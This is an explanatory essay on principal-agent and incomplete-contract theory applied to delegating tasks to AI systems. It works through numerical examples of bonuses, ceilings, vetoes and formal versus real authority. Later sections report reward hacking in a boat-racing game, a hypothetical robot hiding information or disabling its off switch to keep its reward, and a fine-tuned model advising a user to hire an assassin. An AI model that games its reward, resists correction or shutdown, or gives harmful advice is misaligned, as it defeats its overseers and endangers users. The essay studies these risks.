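# Delegation and Loss of Control: Principal-Agent Models Applied to Advanced AI

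## Principals, agents and contracts

A principal-agent relationship arises when one party, the principal, has another, the agent, carry out a task and leaves the agent some discretion over how to do it. Shareholders are principals to company managers, as patients are to their doctors. The agent usually knows things that the principal does not, and may also want something different, so the principal has to decide how much to leave to the agent and on what terms. Economists have built formal models of that decision since the 1970s, and more recently lawyers and computer scientists have applied them to AI systems. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses the models to analyse programs that order groceries, book flights or run market research with little human involvement, and finds the same problems of information, discretion and loyalty. A further worry with more advanced systems is that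 a principal might hand over discretion and then be unable to get it back.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons engage another to perform a service on their behalf and delegate some decision-making authority to that person. The common law definition in the American *Restatement of Agency*, which Kolt discusses alongside the economic theory, also requires both sides to consent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning that the agent owes the principal loyalty. Economists, by contrast, assume that the agent looks after its own interests, and they work out what it costs to align those interests with the principal's.

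Two of the words need care where AI is concerned. Computer scientists call a program an agent when it plans and acts by itself. The economist's "agent" is a role, and an AI system fills it only when it carries out a task for someone else with some say over how. A contract, in turn, is any enforceable rule that ties what the agent receives to what it does or to what results. (A reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour in training, is a contract only by analogy.)

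### Hidden action and hidden information

In *The Theory of Incentives I*, Laffont and Martimort (2001) name conflicting objectives and dispersed information as the two conditions that together make delegation difficult. If the agent wants something different but has no private information, the principal can write a contract that controls the agent perfectly, because any departure from instructions is visible and punishable. If the agent has private information but wants exactly what the principal wants, the two are a team, and their only problem is to pass information to the right person in time. Both conditions are common. As Kenneth Arrow observed in 1968, people choose an agent for its specialised knowledge, and because they lack that knowledge themselves, they can't fully check its work.

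The agent's private knowledge comes in two forms. With hidden action, also called moral hazard, the principal cannot see what the agent does, such as how hard a salesperson tries or how carefully a surgeon reads the notes. With hidden information, also called adverse selection, the agent knows something about itself or the task that the principal does not, such as what the job will cost.

In the standard model, the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a court enforces whatever the two sides agree. The offer must satisfy a participation constraint, meaning that the agent must expect to do at least as well by accepting as it would with no agreement (its outside option). If the agent's action is hidden, the offer must also satisfy an incentive constraint, meaning that the agent does at least as well by doing what the principal wants as by doing anything else. Often the model also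 includes limited liability, so the agent cannot be made to pay more than it has.

### A worked example

A business owner hires a salesperson to win one client. Winning the client is worth 100 to her, and failing to win it is worth nothing. The chance of success is 0.4 if he coasts and 0.8 if he makes an effort, but the effort costs him the equivalent of 10. His outside option is worth zero, he has no savings, and his pay cannot be negative. Both are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average amount of money they expect.

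Effort is worthwhile, since it adds 40 to the job's expected value and costs 10. If the owner could watch him work, she would pay him 10 only if he made the effort. Her expected gain would be 80 − 10 = 70, and he would be as well off as if he had stayed at home.

She cannot watch him, however. All she sees is whether the client signs, so she offers a bonus *b* for success and nothing for failure. He makes the effort if

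0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*,

which gives *b* ≥ 25. (By convention, an agent who is indifferent does what the principal wants.) With a bonus of 25 his expected pay is 0.8 × 25 = 20, of which 10 covers his effort. The other 10 is an agency rent: what an agent receives beyond the least that would make it accept the task. The owner keeps 80 − 20 = 60 of a possible 70. That is still better than offering no bonus and letting him coast, which would bring her 40.

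A bonus of 12.5 would be enough for him to accept the job, but not to make him work. If he worked, he would expect to earn 10, which would only cover his effort and leave him a net zero. If he idled, he would still expect to earn 0.4 × 12.5 = 5. The bonus has to be large enough to make working at least as good for him as idling, which requires 25. His rent is then what he could expect to earn by idling, 0.4 × 25 = 10. If an idle salesperson never won a client, a bonus of 12.5 would be enough and there would be no rent.

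### Where the rent comes from

The owner can eliminate the salesperson's rent without seeing what he does, if he has enough money to pay for the job up front. Suppose he has 10 in the bank and the owner charges him 10. As before, he then gets 25 if the client signs and nothing otherwise. The gap between success and failure is still 25, so he still makes the effort. His expected pay is now 20 − 10 = 10, which just covers the effort, and the owner gets her full 70.

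So hidden action alone does not create rents, at least when the agent is risk-neutral and the principal makes the offer. In the sales example, the rent comes from hidden action combined with the agent's lack of money. If he could pay only 4 up front, he would keep a rent of 6. *On the Optimality of One Size Fits all Contracts* (2012) calls what the principal leaves to the agent in such cases a "limited-liability rent".

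The rent mostly shifts money from the principal to the agent, until it grows large enough to change the principal's plans. A numerical example in Di Tillio's lecture notes, *Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, adds a minimum wage of 100 euros to a contract between a firm and a manager. The firm's profit falls by 75 euros and the manager's expected wage rises by the same amount, from 625 to 700, so nothing is wasted. Waste arises when the firm has another use for its resources that is worth slightly less than the project's profit without the wage floor but more than its profit with it. The firm then drops a project it would otherwise have carried out.

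The same thing can happen to effort. If the client is worth only 40 to the owner, effort still adds 16 to the expected value at a cost of 10, so a faithful salesperson would make it. But the owner would get 32 − 20 = 12 if she paid for effort and 16 if she let him coast, so she doesn't pay for it. With these numbers, she pays for effort only when the client is worth at least 50, although effort is worth its cost whenever the client is worth at least 25.

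Competition for the job removes this kind of rent only if the competitors can put up money, or something else that they would lose by failing. If ten salespeople with savings want a job that carries a rent of 10, they would bid the rent away by offering to pay for the job. Without savings, a rival can only offer to accept a smaller bonus, and the owner should refuse, because at a bonus of 20 he would net 8 by coasting and only 6 by working.

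Hidden information can produce a rent even when the agent has plenty of money. Suppose a task is worth 80 to the principal and costs the agent either 10 or 30, with equal odds, and only the agent knows which. A price of 30 gets the task done every time and leaves the principal 50. A price of 10 attracts only the low-cost agent and leaves the principal 35 on average. So the principal offers 30, and a low-cost agent earns a rent of 20. An up-front fee can't recover that rent without driving the high-cost agent away. But if the agent learned its cost only after signing, a risk-neutral agent with savings would pay 10 beforehand for the chance of gaining 20, leaving no rent on average.

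Risk aversion, by contrast, makes delegation more expensive without enriching the agent. Suppose the agent's satisfaction is the square root of its pay, effort reduces that satisfaction by 2 units, and its outside option gives it 4. If the principal could see the effort, a flat wage of 36 would be enough (the square root of 36 is 6, less 2 for the effort). Suppose instead that the principal cannot see it, and that effort again raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. The cheapest contract that the agent will accept and that induces effort then pays 49 for success and 4 for failure, which averages 40. The principal pays 4 more, but the agent is no better off because the extra money only compensates it for the risk. Di Tillio draws the same contrast between a wage floor, which moves surplus from the firm to the worker, and risk aversion, which destroys some of it.

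### Agency cost

Jensen and Meckling measure the cost of imperfect delegation against a perfectly faithful agent. The cost is the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of its good behaviour (bonding), and the residual loss, which is the harm to the principal from any remaining gap between the agent's decisions and the best ones. Monitoring here includes budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation.

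Each part has a counterpart in the sales example. The up-front payment of 10 works as a guarantee. When the client is worth only 40 and the owner accepts low effort from the salesperson, the forgone effort is a residual loss. To illustrate monitoring, suppose the client is worth 100 again and the owner can pay 6 for an inspection that shows for certain whether the salesperson tried. She then pays him 10 for effort, as she would if she had watched him herself.

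| Arrangement (client worth 100) | Owner's expected gain | Salesperson's gain after effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort visible, flat pay of 10 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Effort hidden, no savings, bonus of 25 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Effort hidden, 10 paid up front, bonus of 25 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Effort hidden, inspection costing 6, pay of 10 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| No bonus, no effort | 40 | 0 | 40 |

In the inspection row, the owner gains 4 and the salesperson loses 10, so together they are 6 worse off. Agency cost and agency rent are therefore different quantities. A rent is a cost to the principal but a gain to the agent, while the cost of an inspection or of risk is lost to both. An agency cost also doesn't prove that delegating was a mistake. The owner who keeps 60 has less than she would have had with a faithful salesperson, but she couldn't find one, and she may still have done far better than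 if she had pursued the client herself.

### Complete and incomplete contracts

The owner's contract covers every case that can arise, because the client either signs or does not. This makes it a complete contract, which *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes as one in which everything that can ever happen is written down. A complete contract can still involve hidden action, as this one does, because the owner cannot see the salesperson's effort.

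Hart notes that real contracts are "poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things". A contract is incomplete when it leaves some situations or actions uncovered. Perhaps nobody foresaw them, or listing them all would have cost too much. The matter may also be what Laffont and Martimort call nonverifiable, meaning that both parties can see what happened but no court can. Somebody must still decide what to do when the contract doesn't specify it, and the right to make that decision is the residual control right.

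Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, identify ownership with the right to decide what a contract leaves open. Their simplest case is a publisher who has ordered a fixed number of copies from a printer. The book sells well and the publisher wants more, but the contract doesn't cover a second print run. Whoever owns the press then decides whether to print one.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a second run is worth 50 to the publisher and costs 20 to print, for a gain of 30. If the printer owns the press, he can refuse, so they bargain and perhaps split the gain, 15 each. If the publisher owns it, she orders the run and keeps all 30. The books get printed either way. But suppose there is demand for a second run only if the publisher has first spent 20 on promotion, which the contract could not cover either. She will spend the 20 if she expects to gain 30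 from the run, but not if she expects 15. In this theory, the allocation of control does its damage early, because people decline to invest when someone else will be able to take the proceeds. Giving the publisher the press also weakens the printer's incentives, since he then has less reason to think of ways to run it better.

Owning an asset is of limited use if the owner cannot replace the person who runs it. Hart describes a power plant that buys the coal mine next door so that it can decide what kind of coal to dig. As owner, the plant can dismiss a mine manager who refuses to follow orders. But if nobody else can run the mine, the manager can demand a huge pay rise for obeying, and the plant gains little from the purchase even though its legal right to decide is not in doubt.

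Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a serious objection to the theory. Roughly, they argued that parties who can foresee what they stand to gain or lose can write a contract that induces them to reveal the missing details later, even if they cannot describe those details now. According to VoxEU, this objection is why nearly all of Hart's recent work at the time of his 2016 Nobel prize ignored residual control rights. The objection concerns why rational parties would leave gaps that matter. It does not change the definitions, and someone still has to fill any gap that does exist.

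Two questions follow for anyone who delegates to an AI system. The first is how much of the decision passes to the agent along with the task, given that the party with the recognised right to decide (formal authority) may not be the one with effective control over the decision (real authority). The second is who the principal is when contracts fail. The salesperson works for his 25 because a court would make the owner pay it. Without the court, the terms "principal" and "agent" still show who hired whom but no longer show who decides.

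## What a principal gives up by delegating

There is a simple argument that a principal always gives up some control by delegating. She hires an agent for knowledge or skills that she lacks. He can use them only if she leaves him some discretion, but that discretion also lets him make choices she would not have made.

The argument does not cover agents who know no more than the principal, such as a typist taking dictation, who saves the letter's author time without deciding anything that matters. Economists have spent almost fifty years working out how much discretion to give agents who do know more, and what the principal loses by doing so. Their models separate two meanings of "losing control". The principal may no longer make the choice, or she may end up with a worse outcome, and the first often happens without the second.

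### Delegation without payments

The owner in the sales example steered her salesperson with a bonus, but many principals can't do this. A mayor, for instance, can't normally pay the city engineer more for choosing a cheaper repair. Bengt Holmström studied this case in his 1977 dissertation at Stanford and again in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). If the principal cannot tie the agent's pay to his decision, she can only set the list of decisions he may take, and he picks the one he likes best.

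The standard example in this literature has a single unknown number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose this number, *x*, is the right amount to spend on repairing a bridge, in millions of dollars. The engineer has inspected the bridge and knows *x*, but the mayor doesn't. If the city spends *y* million, the mayor's loss is (*y* − *x*)², so an error of $200,000 is four times as bad for her as an error of $100,000. The engineer likes sturdy bridges, and his loss is (*y* − *x* − *b*)², where his bias, *b*, is how much more he wants to spend than she would if she knew *x*. With *b* = 0.1, the difference is always $100,000.

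If the mayor decides herself, her best choice is to spend 500,000. Her expected loss is then the variance of *x*, 1/12, or about 0.083. If she lets the engineer decide, he spends *x* + *b*, and her loss is *b*² = 0.01 whatever the state of the bridge.

She has now given up the choice entirely, and the engineer never spends the amount she wants. Yet her expected loss is about an eighth of what it was, because overspending by 100,000 every time is much less harmful than missing by 250,000 on average. If she had to either decide alone or leave everything to him, she should keep the decision only if his bias were above the square root of 1/12, about 0.29.

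### Asking for advice instead

The mayor may be able to use what the engineer knows without handing him the decision. She could ask him what the bridge needs and then decide for herself. Often she can't check the evidence he offers, but when she can, she may learn *x* and spend exactly that, without giving him any discretion.

Suppose an agent can only tell the principal a figure, and he wants her to act on one that is 100,000 too high. If she believed whatever he said, he would add 100,000 to the true figure. If she expected that and subtracted 100,000, he would add 200,000, and so on. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information gets through when both sides understand this. In effect, the agent tells the principal only which of several intervals the true value lies in.

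The bridge example allows at most two intervals. The engineer reports either a small repair (*x* below 300,000) or a large one (*x* above 300,000), and the mayor spends the midpoint of the interval he names, either 150,000 or 650,000. He has no reason to lie, because he prefers the lower figure if the bridge needs less than 300,000 and the higher one if it needs more. If it needs exactly 300,000, he would like to spend 400,000, which is halfway between her two responses, so he doesn't mind which he gets. Her expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. That is much less than the 0.083 she would lose with no advice, but about three times what she would lose by letting him decide.

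The engineer would not report honestly under a code with three or more intervals. Honesty at every boundary requires each interval to be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, which here is 400,000. Three intervals would therefore take up more than 1.2 million, and the whole range is only 1 million. Three would fit if the bias were 0.05 of the range. If it were 0.25 or more, even two would not fit, and the principal would learn nothing from the engineer's advice.

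In general, if the advice splits the range into *N* intervals, the mayor's expected loss is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

With two intervals, the second term is exactly *b*², which equals her whole loss from full delegation, and with more intervals it is larger. The first term adds further loss, so in this example delegation beats advice whenever the advice is at all informative. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal does better to give control to a better-informed agent than to communicate with him, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

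As the engineer's interests approach the mayor's, her loss from relying on his advice shrinks more slowly than her loss from delegating to him. For small biases, the loss is roughly *b*/3 with the best advice and *b*² with delegation. At *b* = 0.01, these are about 0.0033 and 0.0001. Even a slight bias makes exact figures unbelievable, and the resulting vagueness increases her loss more than the bias itself does.

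The result depends on the mayor knowing the engineer's bias and on that bias being the same whatever the engineer finds. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, note that when the conflict itself depends on what the agent privately knows, advice may carry more information, and either taking advice or delegating fully can be better for the principal. They tested such a case in a laboratory experiment. A manager had three possible projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, one project paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, another did the reverse, and the third, a compromise, paid each of them 80. The manager could either hear from the worker and then decide, or let the worker choose.

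Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed, and they distorted it when interests conflicted, so their messages carried more information than the simplest version of the theory predicts. Managers often kept the decision for themselves, and their choice between advice and delegation was not clearly related to the likelihood of conflict. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest share of trusting managers may be enough to make honesty worthwhile for calculating workers too, as long as interests agree. Real advice may therefore be better than the bridge example implies, at least when the adviser usually has nothing to gain from lying.

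### Ceilings and vetoes

The mayor can also let the engineer spend any amount up to a ceiling. Spending bills often work this way, setting a maximum and leaving the executive free to spend less.

The best ceiling for the bridge is 1 − *b*, or 900,000. If the bridge needs less than 800,000, the engineer spends as much as he wants. Otherwise he spends the full 900,000, which is the midpoint of the remaining range, 800,000 to 1 million. The ceiling is therefore the amount the mayor would pick if she knew only that he wanted to spend at least that much. Her expected loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or about 0.0087, compared with 0.010 under full delegation.

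The saving is small because the ceiling matters only a fifth of the time. It grows with the bias:

| Engineer's bias | Mayor decides alone | Best advice | Full delegation | Delegation capped at 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
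| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.3, full delegation is worse for the mayor than deciding alone, but delegation with a ceiling of 700,000 cuts her loss by about a third. At a bias of 0.5, the ceiling falls to 500,000 and the engineer always spends all of it, so delegating leaves her no better off than deciding alone.

Holmström proved that in this example no other list of permitted decisions does better than a single unbroken range. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, give conditions under which the same is true more generally, and show that these conditions hold when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Otherwise the best list may have gaps. In the experiment by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, a manager who delegates should in theory leave all three projects open if the chance that interests agree is above 70%. Between 52% and 70% she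 should rule out the project that hurts her most in a conflict, and below 52% she should permit only one. The managers who delegated did impose tighter restrictions as conflict became more likely.

A ceiling helps only if the mayor lets the engineer choose freely below it. When the engineer asks for 600,000, she can work out that the bridge needs 500,000, and she will be tempted to cut the budget. If he expects the cut, he will ask for more, and the mayor will again be relying on strategic advice. Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, study principals who can commit only partly. In their model, a ceiling is still best for small biases, and giving the decision away altogether, which they call outsourcing, can be best only if the principal's commitment is weak enough.

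The mayor could also delegate but keep a veto. The engineer would propose a figure, and she would either accept it or fall back on a standing plan to spend 500,000. With a bias of 0.1, this can leave her worse off than full delegation would, even though she never has to accept a proposal that she expects to be worse than the plan.

Suppose the standing plan is to spend 500,000 on a bridge that needs 450,000, and the engineer proposes 550,000. If the mayor infers the true figure, she will veto the proposal, because the standing plan is closer to it. To avoid a veto, the engineer has to propose a figure large enough to persuade her that the standing plan falls well short. In one equilibrium (a pattern of proposals and responses from which neither side wants to depart), bridges that need between 400,000 and 600,000 get the standing 500,000. Those that need between 600,000 and 800,000 get 900,000,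 and all the others get what the engineer wants, which is 100,000 more than they need. The city therefore spends 900,000 on a bridge that needs 650,000, when it would have spent 750,000 with full delegation. The mayor's expected loss is 0.015, compared with 0.010 under full delegation.

Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. In extreme cases she would not want to delegate fully anyway, and the veto guarantees that she does no worse on average than her standing plan. A ceiling can help where a veto hurts because she sets the ceiling in advance, so the engineer gains nothing by trying to influence her beliefs. With a veto, her decision depends on what she infers from his proposal.

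Dessein also finds that the principal sometimes does best to give control to an intermediary. Suppose the engineer's bias is 0.3 and the mayor puts a deputy with half that bias in charge. The engineer's advice is useless to the mayor but somewhat useful to the deputy, whose preferences are closer to the engineer's. The mayor's expected loss is then about 0.066, which is lower than if she decided alone or delegated fully to the engineer, although a ceiling would reduce it further.

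### Formal and real authority

The engineer knew about the bridge from the start, but many agents have to find things out first, and they will make less effort to do so if they expect to be overruled. Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* by distinguishing formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control). Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, for example, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. A boss with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if he is much better informed and their aims are not too far apart.

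In the model, a principal and an agent face several projects that look identical until someone investigates. At least one would be very bad for each of them, so neither wants to pick blindly. Each can make an effort to learn what all the projects are worth, and may succeed. If the principal keeps formal authority and learns the values, she picks her favourite. If only the agent learns them, he recommends his favourite, and she accepts because it is still better for her than doing nothing. He then has real authority, although she has formal authority. If she delegates formal authority, an informed agent picks his favourite and she cannot overrule him. An agent who has not learned the values takes her suggestion if she has one.

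Suppose the principal has a 0.6 chance of knowing what the projects are worth, and each side values its own favourite at 1. The agent gets 0.5 on average from the principal's favourite. He can choose the probability *e* that he learns what the projects are worth, but this choice lowers his payoff by *e*²/2.

If she keeps formal authority, his effort benefits him only in the 40% of cases where she doesn't know. He therefore stops at *e* = 0.4, beyond which the extra effort outweighs his expected gain. If she delegates, he can always act on his findings. He gets 1 with them and expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from following her suggestions without them, so he raises his effort to the difference, 0.7.

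Whether she gains from the extra effort depends on how much she likes what he chooses. If his favourite project is worth 0.9 to her, her expected payoffs are

keeping authority: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.744

delegating: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81.

If his favourite is worth only 0.5 to her, she gets 0.68 by keeping authority and 0.53 by delegating. With these numbers, she does better by delegating if his favourite is worth about 0.78 or more to her.

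The change in her payoff has two parts, the loss of control and the agent's additional effort. If his effort stayed at 0.4, both would be informed in 24% of cases, and in those she would get 0.9 instead of 1. This loss of control lowers her payoff by 0.024, but his additional effort raises it by 0.09, so she gains overall. When his choice is worth only 0.5 to her, the loss of control lowers her payoff by 0.12. The additional effort then also hurts her slightly, because she gets 0.5 when he is informed and would get 0.6 on average when he is not. Aghion and Tirole note that a principal in that position might as well keep the decision. For the same reason, they expect companies to keep decisions about the activities they know best.

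In the sales example, an inspection made the salesperson work. Here, the agent does less when the principal is more likely to know the answer. Aghion and Tirole explain the difference by what the two sides know in advance. In monitoring models, both know which actions are wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes, and closer monitoring deters those actions. In Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody knows beforehand which project is right, and the agent has much less reason to look for it if the principal is likely to find it anyway.

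A principal can therefore be worse off for knowing more. If she had no chance of learning anything in this example, the agent would make the maximum effort, and she would get 0.9 from his choice without giving up any formal authority. Aghion and Tirole list several factors with a similar effect in real organisations, including overworked managers, urgent decisions, and a superior's reputation for intervening only when it matters to her. Each gives subordinates more real authority without changing the organisation chart.

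The principal's formal authority can also make the agent withhold information. Suppose he already knows something that would make it easier for her to investigate the projects. If she has the right to overrule him, telling her makes her more likely to do so. In the example he would still tell her, because he gets 0.5 when she chooses and can expect only 0.4 from his own chance of learning the answer. If her choice were worth just 0.3 to him, he would say nothing. If he had formal authority himself, he would always tell her, because what she knows could then only help him.

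A principal may have reason to delegate a decision even when the agent knows no more about it than she does. Aghion and Tirole argue that she should give away decisions that matter a lot to the agent and little to her, because he will then accept a lower wage or let her have her way on something else. For example, people care about choosing their own clothes and hairstyle, and their employers may not care much.

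Real authority follows information, so a principal can lose control even without delegating. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies this idea to companies that use AI systems to support decisions. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers approve every decision. A manager who chooses from three suppliers on a system's shortlist has full formal authority over the choice, but she can't pick a fourth she has never heard of. This is an inference from the theory, since Park's experiments measure how far a change of context shifts a model's recommendations, not how often managers reject them.

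### The choice and the outcome

If the engineer wants exactly what the mayor wants (*b* = 0), she loses nothing by delegating to him. She also loses nothing by taking his advice and deciding herself, because he has no reason to distort the figure. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal likewise loses nothing by delegating if each side values the other's favourite project as highly as its own. With the numbers above, she then gets 0.76 whether or not she delegates.

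A mayor who lets an agent decide how much the city spends gives up that choice, even if he picks the figure she would have picked. She learns the figure afterwards, and it matches hers only because he shares her priorities. She may be wrong to think he does, and their priorities may also diverge if hers change and his do not. Whether she can take the decision back is a separate question, as is what she should do when she doesn't know the agent's bias, as people who delegate to AI systems often don't.

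Even an agent who shares the principal's aims can make mistakes if gathering information takes effort. If both initially favor the same option, the agent may investigate only enough to confirm that view. In some models, the principal does better with a slightly biased agent, who starts out less sure of the answer and whose mistakes are spread more evenly across the options.

So delegation requires the principal to give up some choice. The agent's private knowledge can make a difference only if part of the outcome depends on what he knows and she doesn't, and she can't choose that part herself. A ceiling narrows the range of outcomes that depend on his knowledge. If he only advises her, she keeps the formal decision, but the engineer's word still determines whether the city spends 150,000 or 650,000.

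Delegating does not necessarily make the principal worse off. Full delegation to the engineer has an agency cost of 0.01, but it still leaves the mayor 0.073 better off than deciding alone would.

The mayor's calculation assumes that the engineer can only pick a sum of money. She knows the whole range of sums and can rule out any part of it in advance. But agents can often take other actions that the principal never thought to permit or forbid.

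## AI systems as agents under incomplete instructions

Designers can rarely list everything an AI system might do. OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for earning points. The program learned to circle a group of targets that gave points, and it never finished the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use this case to argue that a reward function resembles an incomplete contract. Training adjusts a system so that it scores higher on its reward function. If the scores matched what people want in every situation, the function would be like a complete contract. In practice, designers get the scores right for the situations they thought about and wrong for some of the others. They call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and want designers to plan for these errors, just as economists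 look for the best incomplete contract when a complete one isn't possible.

### Why the gaps exist

Suppose a grocer agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas, delivered next Tuesday. The agreement looks complete, but neither side means the grocer to pay for rotten peas or the farmer to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list the usual reasons for such gaps and match each with a reason why reward functions go wrong:

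| Why contracts are incomplete | Why reward functions go wrong |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every case | Designers overlook side effects |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | More engineering costs too much |
| Nobody can describe the matter precisely, or prove it in court | No known technique can teach it to the system |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward when they know more |
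| The parties leave disputes to a third party, such as a court | Designers leave a third party to fill in the rest |
| One side keeps quiet or stays vague to gain an advantage | Designers hide information from the system on purpose, or the system acts to preserve its current reward |

Some of these pairs fit better than others. A designer doesn't need to prove anything in court, so she can reward anything she can measure, including things a contract could not cover. But she may have to spell out things that any human worker would understand from a word or two.

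In 2018, the idea that a system might act to preserve its reward was speculative. A robot that predicts people will rewrite its reward function may score better under the current function by withholding information that would lead them to rewrite it, or even by disabling its off switch.

People who use a finished system also leave gaps in their instructions. Kolt considers a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The user does not specify whether the agent may use any platform, whether it must report to the user along the way, or whether it may pass some of the work to other agents.

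### The vase

Dario Amodei and colleagues described a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and is later put to work in a room with a vase of water in its path. Suppose the robot gets one point per box and can move 20 boxes an hour by going straight through the vase, or 19 by going around it. It then scores one point more per hour if it breaks the vase.

Suppose a customer hires a human mover at $2 a box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases. The mover goes around a vase in her path even though this costs her $2 an hour. If she breaks the $100 vase, she may have to pay for it. She may also lose the job, damage her reputation with other customers, or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that her contract includes implied terms, which law and custom supply. Both sides know this when they sign, so they can leave a lot out.

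The robot's designers could subtract points for broken vases, but that would not protect a cat sleeping in the next room. They could penalise every change to the room, but that would also penalise moving the boxes. And sometimes the robot should break the vase, for example if the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need. The right choice might change again if the vase were sacred and those patients believed that breaking it would slow their recovery. A human mover can usually work out what the people around her would condemn, and in hard cases she can ask a lawyer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need a similar ability to predict what a community would condemn, and that designers must make predicted condemnation count against an action.

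The robot would therefore need to know the implied term and give it some weight. Language models have made the knowledge easier to supply, since a system trained on vast amounts of human writing can explain why movers shouldn't break vases. But knowing the term doesn't ensure that the robot will give it weight. A human mover who breaks a vase can lose money and reputation, whereas a fine affects a robot's behavior only if its designers have made it do so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that external penalties will be hard to carry over to AI, while guilt and shame have a more natural counterpart in its design.

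### Work that nobody can measure

Designers may know exactly what they want and still be unable to score it. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this problem in 1991 for agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. They found that tying pay strongly to the measured tasks can draw effort away from the others. Their example was a teacher whose pay depends on her pupils' test scores.

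Suppose a test point is worth 1 to the pupils and a point of problem-solving skill, which the school can't measure, is worth 2. The teacher can have an easy term, teach thoroughly or drill for the test. Compared with an easy term, teaching thoroughly is worse for her by 2 because it takes more effort, and drilling is worse by 8 because she hates it. The school pays her a salary plus a bonus for each test point.

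| Bonus per test point | What the teacher does | Test points | Problem-solving points | Value to pupils | Her cost | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Easy term | 6 | 10 | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| 0.6 | Thorough teaching | 10 | 10 | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| 1.2 | Drilling | 16 | 4 | 24 | 8 | 16 |

(The total leaves out the bonus itself, which only moves money from the school to the teacher.)

With a bonus of *b* per point, the teacher gains 6*b* from an easy term, 10*b* − 2 from thorough teaching and 16*b* − 8 from drilling. She teaches thoroughly if *b* is between 0.5 and 1, and drills if it is higher. Doubling the bonus from 0.6 to 1.2 lowers total value from 28 to 16, but a school that looked only at test scores would call it a success because scores rise by more than half. If thorough teaching were impossible, the school should pay no bonus, because a small one would change nothing and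 one above 0.8 would make her drill. Holmström and Milgrom used this kind of reasoning to explain why a fixed salary may be best for teachers.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the result to a self-driving car. Its designers can easily reward it for arriving quickly, but rewarding it for letting other drivers merge is much harder. The designers may therefore do better to reward speed less than they could.

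The teacher's dislike of drilling protects her pupils when the bonus is small. If she cared only about the bonus, she would drill for any positive amount, because 16*b* would always be the largest of the three gains. A system trained only on test scores is in that position. Shrinking its reward doesn't help, because its choice depends on how much one goal counts relative to another. The designers have to include some measure of problem solving, but the measure doesn't have to be perfect. In this example, thorough teaching scores higher than drilling as long as problem solving gets more than half its true weight.

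### Hired agents and trained agents

An employer has to make a job worth a worker's while because she arrives with interests of her own. An AI system has no such prior interests, since its designers choose the reward and training produces its dispositions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the relationship between designer and system as cooperative in principle, because the system's goal is supposed to be the designer's own.

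Much of the sales example doesn't apply to an AI system. The system doesn't dislike effort as the salesperson did, though somebody has to pay for its computing. It also has no better offer elsewhere and needs no compensation for risk. Because it has no participation constraint or distaste for work, it earns no rent.

The gaps in the reward remain, however, and so does hidden information. A developer may know every number inside a language model and still not know what the model will do in a new situation. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that although today's systems are built to optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Developers first train a model to predict text and then adjust it with human ratings or written principles. This produces hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can simply look up a goal in them.

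A contract offers incentives to someone who already has goals, whereas a reward function helps determine what an AI system will tend to do. Different tendencies can earn the same reward in training. For example, one robot might learn to move boxes and another to clear everything from one side of the room. They would behave identically as long as that side contained only boxes, but the second would also move a chair left there.

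Training on one task can also change behaviour in others. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write code with security flaws. When a user was having trouble with a spouse, the retrained model suggested hiring an assassin, which the original model did not do.

It is unclear whether language models have stable preferences. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which models chose consistently enough to fit economists' model of a rational agent, and other work that disputes this. But a system can be biased without having a fixed goal, as long as its choices differ predictably from its principal's.

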